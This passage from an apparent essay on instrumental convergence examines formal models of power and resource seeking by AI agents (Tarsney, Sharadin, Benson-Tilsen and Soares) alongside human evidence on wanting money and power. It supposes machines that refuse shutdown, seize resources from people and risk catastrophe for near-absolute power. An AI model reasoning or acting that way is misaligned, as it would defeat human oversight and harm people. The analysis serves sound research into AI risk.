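Permuted interiority avoids this problem because the extra room helps every agent, including those that are nearly undecided. Suppose position A gives a 60 per cent chance of bolts, 30 per cent of nails and 10 per cent of screws. Position B swaps the chances of bolts and screws, and lets the machine move up to five percentage points from one product to another. If the values of the three products are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the machine chooses B about 53 per cent of the time. B's advantage can be slight, and a machine that much prefers bolts to screws still chooses A.

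### What an agent would risk for power

Tarsney accepts that the results about inclusion and interiority may look too trivial to be interesting, and he quotes Gallow's remark that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Unlike the definition Gallow had in mind, Tarsney's definitions don't depend on the agent's goals. He also says that the results are elementary, but that they are tautologies only in the sense that all of mathematics might be.

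His better reply is that they have consequences for what an agent will give up. If a position is strictly better for an agent, there is some risk or cost that the agent would accept to reach it. We can calculate how large a risk in the factory example. Let the machine's favourite product be worth 1, its least favourite 0 and the other one $m$, somewhere in between. The position with 60 per cent control is worth $0.6+0.2m$, and the position with 80 per cent control is worth $0.8+0.1m$. Suppose an attempt to move from 60 to 80 per cent control fails with probability $p$, and that failure leaves the machine with its least favourite product for certain. The attempt is worth making if

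$$p<\frac{0.2-0.1m}{0.8+0.1m}.$$

The right-hand side is 25 per cent when $m$ is 0 and about 11 per cent when $m$ is 1. So without knowing anything about which products the machine prefers, we can predict that it will accept a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome to gain this much control, and refuse a 30 per cent risk.

The result therefore tells us something about behaviour, and in that sense it is not trivial. But the prediction depends on a strong premise, that the new position gives more control over every outcome. Much less is guaranteed if the new position only keeps the old options and adds others. A machine that likes bolts best, for example, would accept no risk to add screws to a choice between bolts and nails.

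Tarsney argues that several items on the usual lists fit his definitions, at least roughly. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so its position contains a single lottery. If it survives, it could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion. Acquiring information fits because, as in Good's theorem, an agent can always ignore what it learns. He admits the fit is looser for resources, since few resources help with every end.

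The argument about survival also involves what he calls "a modicum of idealization", because doing nothing might not have the same results as being destroyed. Other people can react differently to the two. Someone might dismantle a factory to get at a machine that refuses to be switched off, but leave the factory standing if the machine were destroyed. If the machine wanted the factory to stand, surviving would remove that option.

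He also acknowledges that real choices almost always involve trade-offs, so an agent will rarely if ever face two positions that inclusion or interiority can rank. He thinks the results could still be useful approximations, just as economists learn from games that repeat forever although no real game lasts forever. This is plausible where one option is very nearly better in every direction, such as having twice the computing power while giving up little else. The approximation helps less when an agent must choose between two different kinds of control.

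### Removing one outcome or boosting another

Tarsney proves that this last difficulty has no general solution. He constructs a pair of positions for which any measure of power that ranks every pair fails to predict which one a random agent would choose.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected value is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it boosts a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected value is 1/2 if it boosts the good outcome and only 1/3 if it rules out a bad one.

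| Agent | Values of the four outcomes | Removing one outcome | Boosting one outcome | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Removes |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Boosts |
| In between | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Either |

If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, an agent prefers removing to boosting when the other two outcomes are worth more than 1/2 on average. Tarsney's conditions don't determine how often this is so. They allow a population in which nearly every agent is easy to please, and so prefers removing, and another in which nearly every agent is hard to please, and so prefers boosting. Ranking either option above the other is wrong about the agents who prefer the other, and ranking them equally is wrong about both populations.

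He mentions one natural candidate for a complete measure: the highest probability that the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. The two positions above have exactly equal averages, about 0.65. If this measure were convergent, a random agent would be equally likely to choose either position. But in the easily pleased population, nearly all agents would choose to remove an outcome.

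Tarsney concludes that any notion of power built from first principles will either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. Predicting more requires knowing something about the process that gave the agents their goals, but not a full account of what they want. If we learned that a machine counts anything short of one exact result as failure, we could predict that it would boost without knowing what the result was. Under Gallow's conditions, good and bad surprises mirror each other, so the odds between the two positions would again be even. Whether this assumption fits real machines is an empirical question about how their developers train them.

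### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent ranks this position at least as high as any other, because it lets the agent have whatever it likes best. Absolute power is probably impossible, but a position's value changes smoothly as the lotteries in it change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Incompleteness matters less here because nearly absolute power is being compared with something much more limited.

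How much an agent would risk for such power depends on how well it would do otherwise. Suppose that an attempt to gain absolute power succeeds with probability $q$, and that failure brings the agent's worst outcome. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the attempt is worth $q$, so the agent should try if $q$ is greater than the value of its other prospects. In the four-outcome example, the agent that is hard to please can get 1/2 by boosting, so it would try if its chance of success were better than even. The in-between agent would need more than a two-in-three chance, and the one that is easy to please would never try, because it already gets a perfect outcome. An agent whose other prospects are worth only 0.01 would try with a one-in-fifty chance.

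Tarsney therefore expects absolute or near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers that have a good chance of getting it, unless they can already expect to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. He adds that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have randomly drawn goals, and he leaves open that their values may predictably make them uninterested in power. An agent might also dislike seeking power. If such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no means is absolutely convergent. He suspects that strict convergence would still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

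Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that they would accept any topping another friend suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses by it. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the strong thesis, which is about agents that disempower people, so it requires a further premise about conflict. Tarsney finds it plausible that power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the conditions for this to later work.

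The prediction is weakest in a world like the present one, where many agents hold some power and none can hope to control everything. In such a world, an agent that pursues power is unlikely to succeed, and failure has serious consequences. It also gives up things it might want, such as a quiet and private life. Tarsney thinks the convergence of power might be of relatively little use there for predicting what future agents will do.

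## Resources for a small goal and for an unlimited one

Tarsney showed that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict what agents choose. Amounts of a single resource are easier to rank, since a million dollars is more than one. The simplest wording of the weak thesis is therefore that resources help with most goals, with no mention of power. This wording leaves out what the alternative to having resources is and how much better having them is, so we can't tell whether an agent would make any effort to get them.

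### More than what

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, tries to supply the missing comparison. He examines Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent machine would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources almost whatever it wanted. The claim relies on the ordinary idea that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. For example, putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin thinks Bostrom's conclusion is too alarming to accept just because it feels as if more is always better, so he asks what "promotes" means.

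Bostrom writes about raising the chance that a goal will be achieved, but it is hard to say what baseline that chance should be compared with. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who wants tenure. Artie has a 95 per cent chance of it if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally, and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. Because he is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, his chance before he decides is about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75 per cent, but it would be absurd to conclude that this works against tenure, since it is so much better than never publishing. Comparing an act with doing nothing, or with not doing that act, gives the wrong answer in other cases.

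Sharadin's solution, which he and Finnur Dellsén defended earlier in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. We usually leave the comparison out in conversation because everyone knows what it is.

Sharadin imagines someone named Brett, who is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. Without the comparison to poison, this claim sounds alarming, because it suggests that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people almost whatever his goals are. But nobody needs to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face a choice between only those two meals.

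Sharadin applies the same argument to resources. He accepts that acquiring extreme amounts promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but thinks this harmless because agents will rarely if ever have to choose between the two. People could even prevent such choices by guaranteeing every agent, machines included, a basic income. If people are safe only while machines take moderate amounts, a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals provide no such reason. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar serves him as well as a million. If he wants to be middle class, extreme wealth would defeat his purpose.

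So the claim is true only in its harmless version. This argument doesn't really depend on Sharadin's theory of what "promotes" means, because an expected utility maximiser compares each act with all its alternatives anyway. It acquires extreme resources only if doing so is better than every moderate plan, not just better than doing nothing. Anyone who models machines as expected utility maximisers should therefore accept that knowing an act is better than doing nothing tells us very little about whether a machine will do it.

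Sharadin's examples of gum and middle-class life are less decisive against Bostrom, who claims only that resources help with a wide range of goals. A wide range of goals could call for extreme resources even if a wide range of others don't. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect the goals that call for extreme resources to be much more numerous, and that one can't assume this while claiming to know nothing about what goals machines will have.

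He also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. Counting each grain brings the world closer to one in which somebody has counted every grain on the beach, but owning more things does not. Buying a ladder wouldn't promote picking apples on this account either. As Sharadin notes, defenders of the account usually allow that raising the chance of success counts too, which brings back the question of what to compare.

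### Taking from places the agent does not care about

Some writers had suggested that a superintelligent machine would leave people alone because the universe contains plenty of resources elsewhere. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a model to find out when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about.

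"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" models a universe as a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each state a region could be in and cares only about the total value across all regions at the end. The result of every action is certain, and the agent always finds the best strategy.

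The results depend on what they call a cheap lunch, a way of acting in a region that may tie up resources for a while but gives them all back and yields something extra. It is meant to represent things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region, and that a cheap lunch there would use only resources that its plans elsewhere leave idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

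- At least one of the agent's best strategies draws new resources from the region.
- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best strategies draw resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, the same holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's own state could matter to it.

To illustrate the last result, suppose the agent can get a value of 10 from the other regions without the region's resources, and the region's own state can change the total value by at most 2. If the region's resources would raise the value elsewhere to 13, the agent is sure to take some of them. If they would raise it only to 11, the theorem doesn't apply.

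The proofs are short. An agent loses nothing by taking a "cheap lunch" in a region it doesn't care about, because afterwards it has at least as many resources to spend elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They built the model to state the idea formally, not to surprise anyone. *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its writer became slightly more worried about AI as a result.

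Their example, the Bit Universe, shows how the amount of resources an agent wants depends on how much it still has to do. Each region has the same number of slots, and each slot contains a 0, a 1 or a mark showing that the agent has burned it. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields a unit of energy and permanently ruins the slot. The agent can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

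Suppose people live in a region that the agent doesn't care about, the region has three unburned slots, and the agent starts with no energy. If the other regions contain two 0s, the agent burns two of the people's slots to turn both 0s into 1s and has no use for the third. If they contain five 0s, it burns all three. In general, if there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as slots in the people's region, the agent burns all of those slots or all but one.

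Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Designers could also make the agent care a great deal about the people's region, and it would then move resources there. But in the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region still burns nearly every slot there that it doesn't turn into a 1. If the people wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would lose it. Giving their region more weight protects them only if the agent wants the same things for it as they do.

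Two features of the model exclude the goals that Sharadin relies on. Only the final state counts, so no agent in the model can want gum right now. An agent's own stock of resources isn't part of any region's state, so no agent can want to be middle class. The model does allow easy goals, but an agent with one may already have all the resources it can use. The second theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, and the first implies that it does equally well whether or not it takes more. In their informal summary, Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the stronger claim that the agent will take more resources unless its values give it a specific incentive not to. Their proof supports this only when the resources are of some use to the agent.

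Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is not suited to determining when a real machine, which can only approximate the best strategy, would behave this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a trained system may not use extra resources effectively even where they would help. Tarsney adds that results which rely on so many details of the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The most important detail for comparing the model with Sharadin's argument is that a cheap lunch never fails and eventually returns any resources it uses.

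### What the next unit is worth

Each unit of resources usually helps a little less than the one before. Few goals are exactly like buying gum, where extra resources add nothing, or like filling an endless universe with 1s, where every unit adds as much as the last. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a single task and each unit of resources halves its chance of failure. It is sure to fail with no resources, succeeds half the time with one unit, and succeeds three quarters of the time with two.

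Now suppose that each attempt to get another unit has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the task, perhaps because the agent breaks something or provokes somebody.

| Units of resources | Chance of success if the agent simply had them | Added by the last unit | Chance of success if the agent has to get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 49.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 84.9% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6 points | 92.7% |
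| 7 | 99.2% | 0.8 points | 92.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 90.3% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 0.0001 points | 81.8% |

In every row, having one more unit would improve the agent's chances. The usefulness claim is therefore true at every step, however many units the agent already has. But the agent should stop trying after six, because the seventh would add less than the attempt puts at risk. If $f$ is the agent's present chance of failure and $c$ is the chance that an attempt ruins everything, another attempt is worth making only if

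$$(1-c)\left(1-\tfrac{f}{2}\right) > 1-f, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f>\frac{2c}{1+c}.$$

With $c$ at 1 per cent, the agent should try for more only while its chance of failure is above about 2 per cent.

Sharadin's comparisons appear in the last column. Trying for 20 units is far better than having none, which means certain failure, but it is worse than trying for six. However, an agent given 20 units outright would do slightly better than one given six.

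An aversion to taking things from people could have the same effect as the risk. If the agent disliked taking a unit from somebody as much as losing one percentage point of its chance of success, it would stop after six units even if attempts never failed. The aversion would not change what it does early on, because the first unit adds 50 points.

Whether an agent has a reason to get more resources is therefore a different question from how strong that reason is. Sharadin argues mainly about the first, but says in a footnote that dangerous instrumental reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak. He also points out that an agent that always has some reason to do a thing may never do it, if it usually has a stronger reason to do something else. Defenders of convergence sometimes agree. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override a machine is a disadvantage to it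 whatever its goals are, but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

### Certainty and goals without a limit

A defender of the thesis can reply that small goals have no natural stopping point. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, it does better to make more certain that there really are ten than to stop. The same reply applies to Sharadin's gum. A million dollars could make success slightly more likely than a dollar would, because it would pay for someone to check that the shop is open and for a taxi to another one if it isn't.

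This is a good answer to the claim that a dollar serves exactly as well as a million. But it shows only that extra resources have some value to the agent, and Bostrom adds the condition that getting them must have no relevant downside. He expects that condition to become easier to meet as technology improves. For example, once a machine can build probes that copy themselves, launching a single probe could bring in resources from much of the universe, and even a tiny benefit might justify the launch.

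How many units the agent should aim for depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping. The next table gives the best number at different levels of risk. In the second column, each unit halves the chance of failure, as before. In the third, resources help for longer, because the chance of failure falls from 1/2 with one unit to 1/3 with two, 1/4 with three, and so on. In the last column, the agent has a goal without an upper limit. It makes one paperclip from each unit and ends up with none if an attempt goes wrong. Where two amounts are equally good, the table gives the smaller.

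| Chance that an attempt ruins everything | Small goal, gains shrink fast | Small goal, gains shrink slowly | Unlimited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1% | 6 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 31 | 999 |
| One in a million | 19 | 999 | 999,999 |
| None | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's "cheap lunches" belong in the bottom row, where every agent that can still use more resources takes as much as it can get. Bostrom's claim that resources are useful for almost any goal is strongest there. In the rows above, two agents with equally small goals and the same one-in-a-million risk can differ by a factor of more than fifty in how many resources they should try to get. Bostrom's claim holds for both agents, so it can't explain the difference.

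The risk of taking resources also depends on where they are. An unclaimed asteroid might belong near the bottom of the table, and inhabited land higher up if the people there can resist. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that pointing to resources elsewhere isn't enough, because the agent could take those and the Earth's too. Anyone who expects it to spare the Earth has to argue that stripping the planet would use up more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it store about a hundred million joules on average.

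This is a strong argument for an agent with an unlimited goal. An agent with a small goal that had already taken the asteroids would gain little more from the Earth, and even a slight chance of effective resistance could outweigh that gain. The exception is an agent whose main remaining risk of failure is people, for instance because they might switch it off. Resources that protected it from them could still be very valuable.

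The other main reply to Sharadin is that some goals are unlimited. His examples use easy, modest goals, while Bostrom's machines calculate the digits of π. Sharadin answers that pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so it may not be the best plan even for a machine that could use any amount. He is right that such an agent can have a reason to stop. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything, the paperclip maker in the table stops at 99 units. But by then it has accepted a 63 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, whereas the agent with the small goal in the second column stops after accepting about 6 per cent. And if the paperclip maker lost only half a paperclip when an attempt failed, it would never have a reason to stop.

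Sharadin's other answer is that Bostrom would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligent machine might have are unlimited. This is a fair demand if the conclusion is about nearly all possible machines, but for a conclusion about the machines people build, it may be enough that some developers choose unlimited goals, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market. Reasoning about resources cannot settle how common such goals will be.

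Designers could also turn an unlimited goal into a limited one. Thorstad suggests capping the value an agent can place on any outcome, or making the agent averse to risk. A cap moves the agent out of the last column, but leaves the ten-paperclip problem of wanting to be ever more certain. He also suggests having the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability or by its square. Suppose a harmless act is worth 1, and seizing a region's resources is worth 10 but has only a 30 per cent chance of seeming acceptable to people. Multiplying by the probability leaves the seizure worth 3, so the agent still prefers it. Multiplying by the square leaves it worth 0.9, so the agent chooses the harmless act, though it would still choose the seizure if that were worth 12 to begin with.

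## Money and power among people

Humans are the only intelligent agents with varied goals that anyone has observed for long. Their behavior shows how common limited goals are in at least one kind of agent, and how strongly agents with several goals are drawn to useful means. Philosophers were already arguing about which means every person would want, decades before anyone asked the same question about machines.

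### Whatever else a person wants

The philosopher John Rawls needed a list of such means for his theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, their social class or what they wanted from life. They would still know general facts about psychology, economics and biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position*.

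People who don't know their own aims can't choose between principles unless some things are worth having whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls called these things primary goods. They include basic liberties, opportunities, the powers of official positions, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Kis (2002) explains in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the only relevant thing the choosers know about their preferences is that they all prefer some of these goods to none, and more to less.

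Rawls's argument is very close to the usefulness claim, and his choosers know about as little of their own goals as we know of an unknown machine's. Sharadin treats Rawls's list as one of several earlier and more hopeful arguments of the same form. Another is Kant's argument that people of limited ability will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. Kant and Rawls thought that needing the same means gives people reasons to cooperate, whereas Bostrom thinks it could give a machine reasons to take everything.

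Adrian Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism* summarises two objections made to the list in 1973. Adina Schwartz argued that if the choosers prefer more wealth to less, they will design a society based on that preference. A chooser who then discovered she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic aims over those that depend on people's relationships with one another. The choosers might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

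The socialist can give her wealth away, just as an agent with a larger option set can ignore the extra options. That would answer her complaint only if the rest of the world stayed the same as the set grew, and in this case it changes. She objects to living among people who all want more wealth, and she can't alter that by giving away her own share. If she wants to belong to a community that holds its property in common, she needs other people to want it too.

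Piper points out that both objections assume that the choosers are the same people who will later live in the society and regret their choice. Even without that assumption, the objections include the factual claim that extra wealth serves some ways of life better than others. Kis argues that this is fatal to Rawls's method, because the choosers' agreement is acceptable only if the goods are neutral between the different things people want.

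Rawls revised his account in "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (in Sen and Williams, eds., *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). He admitted that his book had not made clear whether the list was a matter for social theory alone or depended on a view of what a person is, and he now said that it depended on a view of the person. He assumed that citizens have two overriding interests, one in understanding and acting on fair terms of cooperation and the other in forming, revising and pursuing their own idea of a good life. The primary goods are what they need to pursue these interests. For example, freedom of movement and choice of occupation are on the list partly because people need them to act on a change of mind. Rawls added that a survey of what people want could not produce the list, because there may be few if any final ends that people usually share.

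A claim that had looked self-evident therefore met factual objections, and Rawls responded by narrowing the set of agents it covered. Nobody could raise a factual objection to "bachelors are unmarried". The revision moved the claim closer to a definition, since anyone with an overriding interest in revising their aims will obviously need some freedom to do so. But Rawls says that the list still presupposes general facts about human wants and abilities and about how people depend on one another. Income and wealth remain on it because people can exchange them for so many other things, and facts of this kind might not hold for a machine.

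### Eight lotteries

Rawls asked what citizens could fairly claim from one another, not what they would try to get. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno came closer to the second question when they asked people how much money they wanted. According to Bain's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022), they asked people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" without worrying about whether it was realistic. Free Malaysia Today's *Most people don't actually want to be millionaires* (2022) gives the number of participants as 7,860.

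Each participant chose one of several hypothetical lotteries. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The researchers told participants that the chance of winning was the same in every lottery, since people might otherwise have thought about what it takes to get rich, such as long hours, risky investments or crime.

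This design removes reasons people might have for not pursuing something they would find useful. Gallow would not try to earn a billion dollars, but in the survey a billion dollars takes no more time to get than ten thousand and is just as likely.

Bain reasoned that people with unlimited wants would always choose the top prize. In every country, only a minority did so, ranging from 8 to 39 per cent. According to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, in 86 per cent of the countries most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

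There were eight prizes, so someone picking at random would choose the largest 12.5 per cent of the time. Gallow counts an act as convergent if agents choose it more often than that. By this test, choosing the largest prize is convergent in Indonesia, where almost 40 per cent of people did so, but not in the country where only 8 per cent did. If we knew only that money is useful, and predicted that a person would take as much as they could, we would usually be wrong.

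The survey doesn't show that people would turn down a larger cheque. Participants said how much money they wanted in their ideal life, and some may have named an amount that would be enough. Anyone who chose $10 million gave up $99.99 billion that they could have passed on to others. Perhaps they did not think of this, thought it wrong for one person to have so much, or did not want the attention that comes with an enormous fortune. Some may also have wanted to seem modest, which was easy because no one was offering real money.

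People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others. This would make sense, because a person can live in only so many houses but could spend $100 billion on other people and still find more who needed help. But when participants ranked their values, those who chose the top prize were no more concerned with helping others than the rest. The University of Exeter reports that the top-prize group placed more value on success, power and independence.

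Some economists responded that there was already good evidence of insatiable wants, as Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* They pointed to work by Richard Easterlin, who used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. It listed ten desirable goods, such as a second car, a vacation home and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more goods than they had.

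In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the data Easterlin had used, because they thought Easterlin had selected subsets of it and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. In the full dataset of 11,865 people, they found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

Reviewers rightly objected that a list of ten goods can't include everything people might want, since someone who has all ten might still want a yacht. Bain answers that the objection applies equally to Easterlin's study. He also points out that the same survey asked more broadly whether people wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Only about half said yes to either. These answers are better evidence of limited wants than the list, though they come from the same researchers as the lottery study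 and from one country.

Money may stay useful to people who say they don't want more of it. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well-being and income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within a country. They found that equal percentage increases in income went with about equal increases in reported well-being, with no sign of an income above which this stopped. If this pattern holds, going from $10,000 to $100,000 a year helps as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million, so each extra dollar helps less than the one before but still helps a little.

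The lottery choices are hard to reconcile with this pattern. If the pattern also held for fortunes, someone who chose $10 million over $100 billion would give up as much well-being as someone who fell from $10 million to $1,000. Few people would knowingly do that. Perhaps the pattern does not hold for wealth far above the incomes the surveys cover, or perhaps people want things other than their own well-being. Some of the association may also exist because happier people earn more. The usefulness of money is therefore much better established for ordinary incomes than for the extreme amounts that Sharadin distinguishes from moderate ones.

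### Power as independence

Psychologists have done similar work on power. M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and four colleagues distinguished power, defined as control over what other people do, from choice, defined as control over one's own outcomes. They suspected that people want both to satisfy a need for personal control. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *It's All About Control* that people who lack power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

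Nine later studies in Europe, the United States and India distinguished two things a powerful position might offer, influence over others and independence from them. People who experienced power as independence wanted it more, but those who experienced it as influence did not. Gaining independence reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

If people seek power as a means to independence, they should want less of it once they have independence by another route, and this is what the studies found. The result supports the idea that power is an instrumental goal for many people. It also suggests that these people would stop seeking power once they had enough to keep others from controlling them.

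Influence may not even be a good means to independence. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498. People who lacked independence also tended to lack influence, but people with a lot of influence were no more independent than others. The University of Kent's *Gaining influence over others does not increase autonomy* (2017) reports that people who move up the hierarchy at work do not feel freer. Someone who seeks a promotion to escape a demanding boss may therefore be disappointed. In such a case the pursuit claim holds, because people act on what they believe will help, but the usefulness claim fails.

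Some of the appeal of power has nothing to do with what it helps people achieve. *Allure of Power* (2025), an economics paper, cites experiments in which people preferred to hold the right to make a decision even when it did not lead to higher payoffs. They may have overestimated how much difference their control made, or they may have liked deciding for themselves. In the second case, deciding is a final goal, and their behaviour is no evidence that power is a convergent means. Economists have mostly neglected the appeal of controlling other people's outcomes, as politicians, managers, parents and online forum moderators do. People may want such control because they care how others fare, so even a generous person can have a reason to want it.

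### The price of a scruple

The lotteries removed the effort and risk of getting rich, but people also have scruples about where their money comes from. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but says he would not abandon them even for a great gain.

An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose Thorstad has $100,000, and each tenfold increase in his wealth is worth one point to him, the pattern Stevenson and Wolfers found for income. He would also lose some number of points by robbing the bank, because he cares about the people he would harm. The table gives the amount he would have to steal to make the robbery worthwhile. In the last column, money beyond $10 million is worth nothing to him, which is roughly what most people in the lottery study seemed to think.

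| Cost of the robbery to him | Money always adds something | Money adds nothing beyond $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Any amount | Any amount |
| 1 point | More than $0.9 million | More than $0.9 million |
| 2 points | More than $9.9 million | No amount is enough |
| 3 points | More than $99.9 million | No amount is enough |

The money is useful to him in every row, so we can't use the usefulness claim to work out which row he is in. To predict whether he will rob a bank with $5 million in the vault, we need to know how strong his scruples are. To predict whether any amount would lead him to rob one, we also need to know whether there is a limit to how useful money can be to him.

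Thorstad uses the example against the strong thesis. He thinks its defenders have to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power. Defenders can partly answer him with the middle column. If more power always adds something, a scruple of fixed strength only raises the amount of power needed to outweigh it, and control of the whole world may be enough. Thorstad's position is safest for agents whose scruples no amount of power can outweigh, or whose other goals have a limit.

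He thinks most people are like this about world domination. Hardly anyone seeks it, and he says this is both because they expect to fail and because they find the prospect unappealing. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because almost nobody has ever had the chance.

### How far people resemble machines

Humans have limited opportunities to gain power. An ambitious person faces millions of others who are about as clever, needs their cooperation for almost everything, and dies within a century. Most people therefore give up little by being moderate, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if power were easy to get. The lotteries were meant to find out, but they only asked people to imagine it. A minority with unlimited wants may also do little harm while none of its members can gain much power. If even one in twelve people would take everything they could, as the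 lowest figure in the survey might suggest, it would matter a great deal how much they could take.

People also adapt their goals to what they can get. Rawls says that citizens with inexpensive tastes have presumably adjusted their likes and dislikes over their lives to the income they could reasonably expect. Someone who grew up with little might imagine an ideal life that costs $1 million because they have never had a reason to imagine a more expensive one. A machine that kept its final goals, as Bostrom expects, would not come to want less because it had little. Human moderation could therefore mislead us about machines here too.

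Nearly everyone needs food, shelter and medical care, and most people want to look after their families. Money helps with all of these, so it would be useful to nearly everyone even if it were useless for most of the goals an agent could possibly have. Much of people's agreement about the value of money comes from these shared goals, so it is weaker evidence for convergence across "a wide range of final goals" than the number of people might suggest.

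Evolution may have made people more inclined to seek power than a machine would be, or less. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and status, and those who enjoyed dominating others may have left more children. If so, some people seek power well beyond the point at which it helps them get anything else they want, and a machine without that history might seek less. But our ancestors also lived in groups whose members depended on one another and could punish cheats. This may have produced the concern for others that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank, and a machine could lack that concern too.

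## Shutdown and resource tests on language models

Researchers can offer a language model the same choice a thousand times, changing a single detail each time, which they can't do with a person. Developers turn these models, which learn from very large amounts of text, into agents by letting them run commands, edit files and use other software. Researchers can give such an agent a task, a budget, an off switch and a rule that stands in the way of the task, and watch what it does. This lets them test both halves of Bostrom's thesis, provided they say beforehand which results would count against it.

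### What would count against each claim

The usefulness claim fails for a particular means if having it does not raise the success rate across varied goals. Testing this doesn't require an agent that wants the means. Researchers could have a model attempt 200 tasks with ordinary computing time and again with ten times as much. The claim would hold for computing time if the extra time helped on 150 tasks, but not if it helped on only 15. The tasks should come from a list compiled for another purpose, because researchers making their own list could choose tasks on which extra time helps. Detecting a small benefit would take more attempts, since with 200 in each condition, chance alone often produces a difference of about five percentage points.

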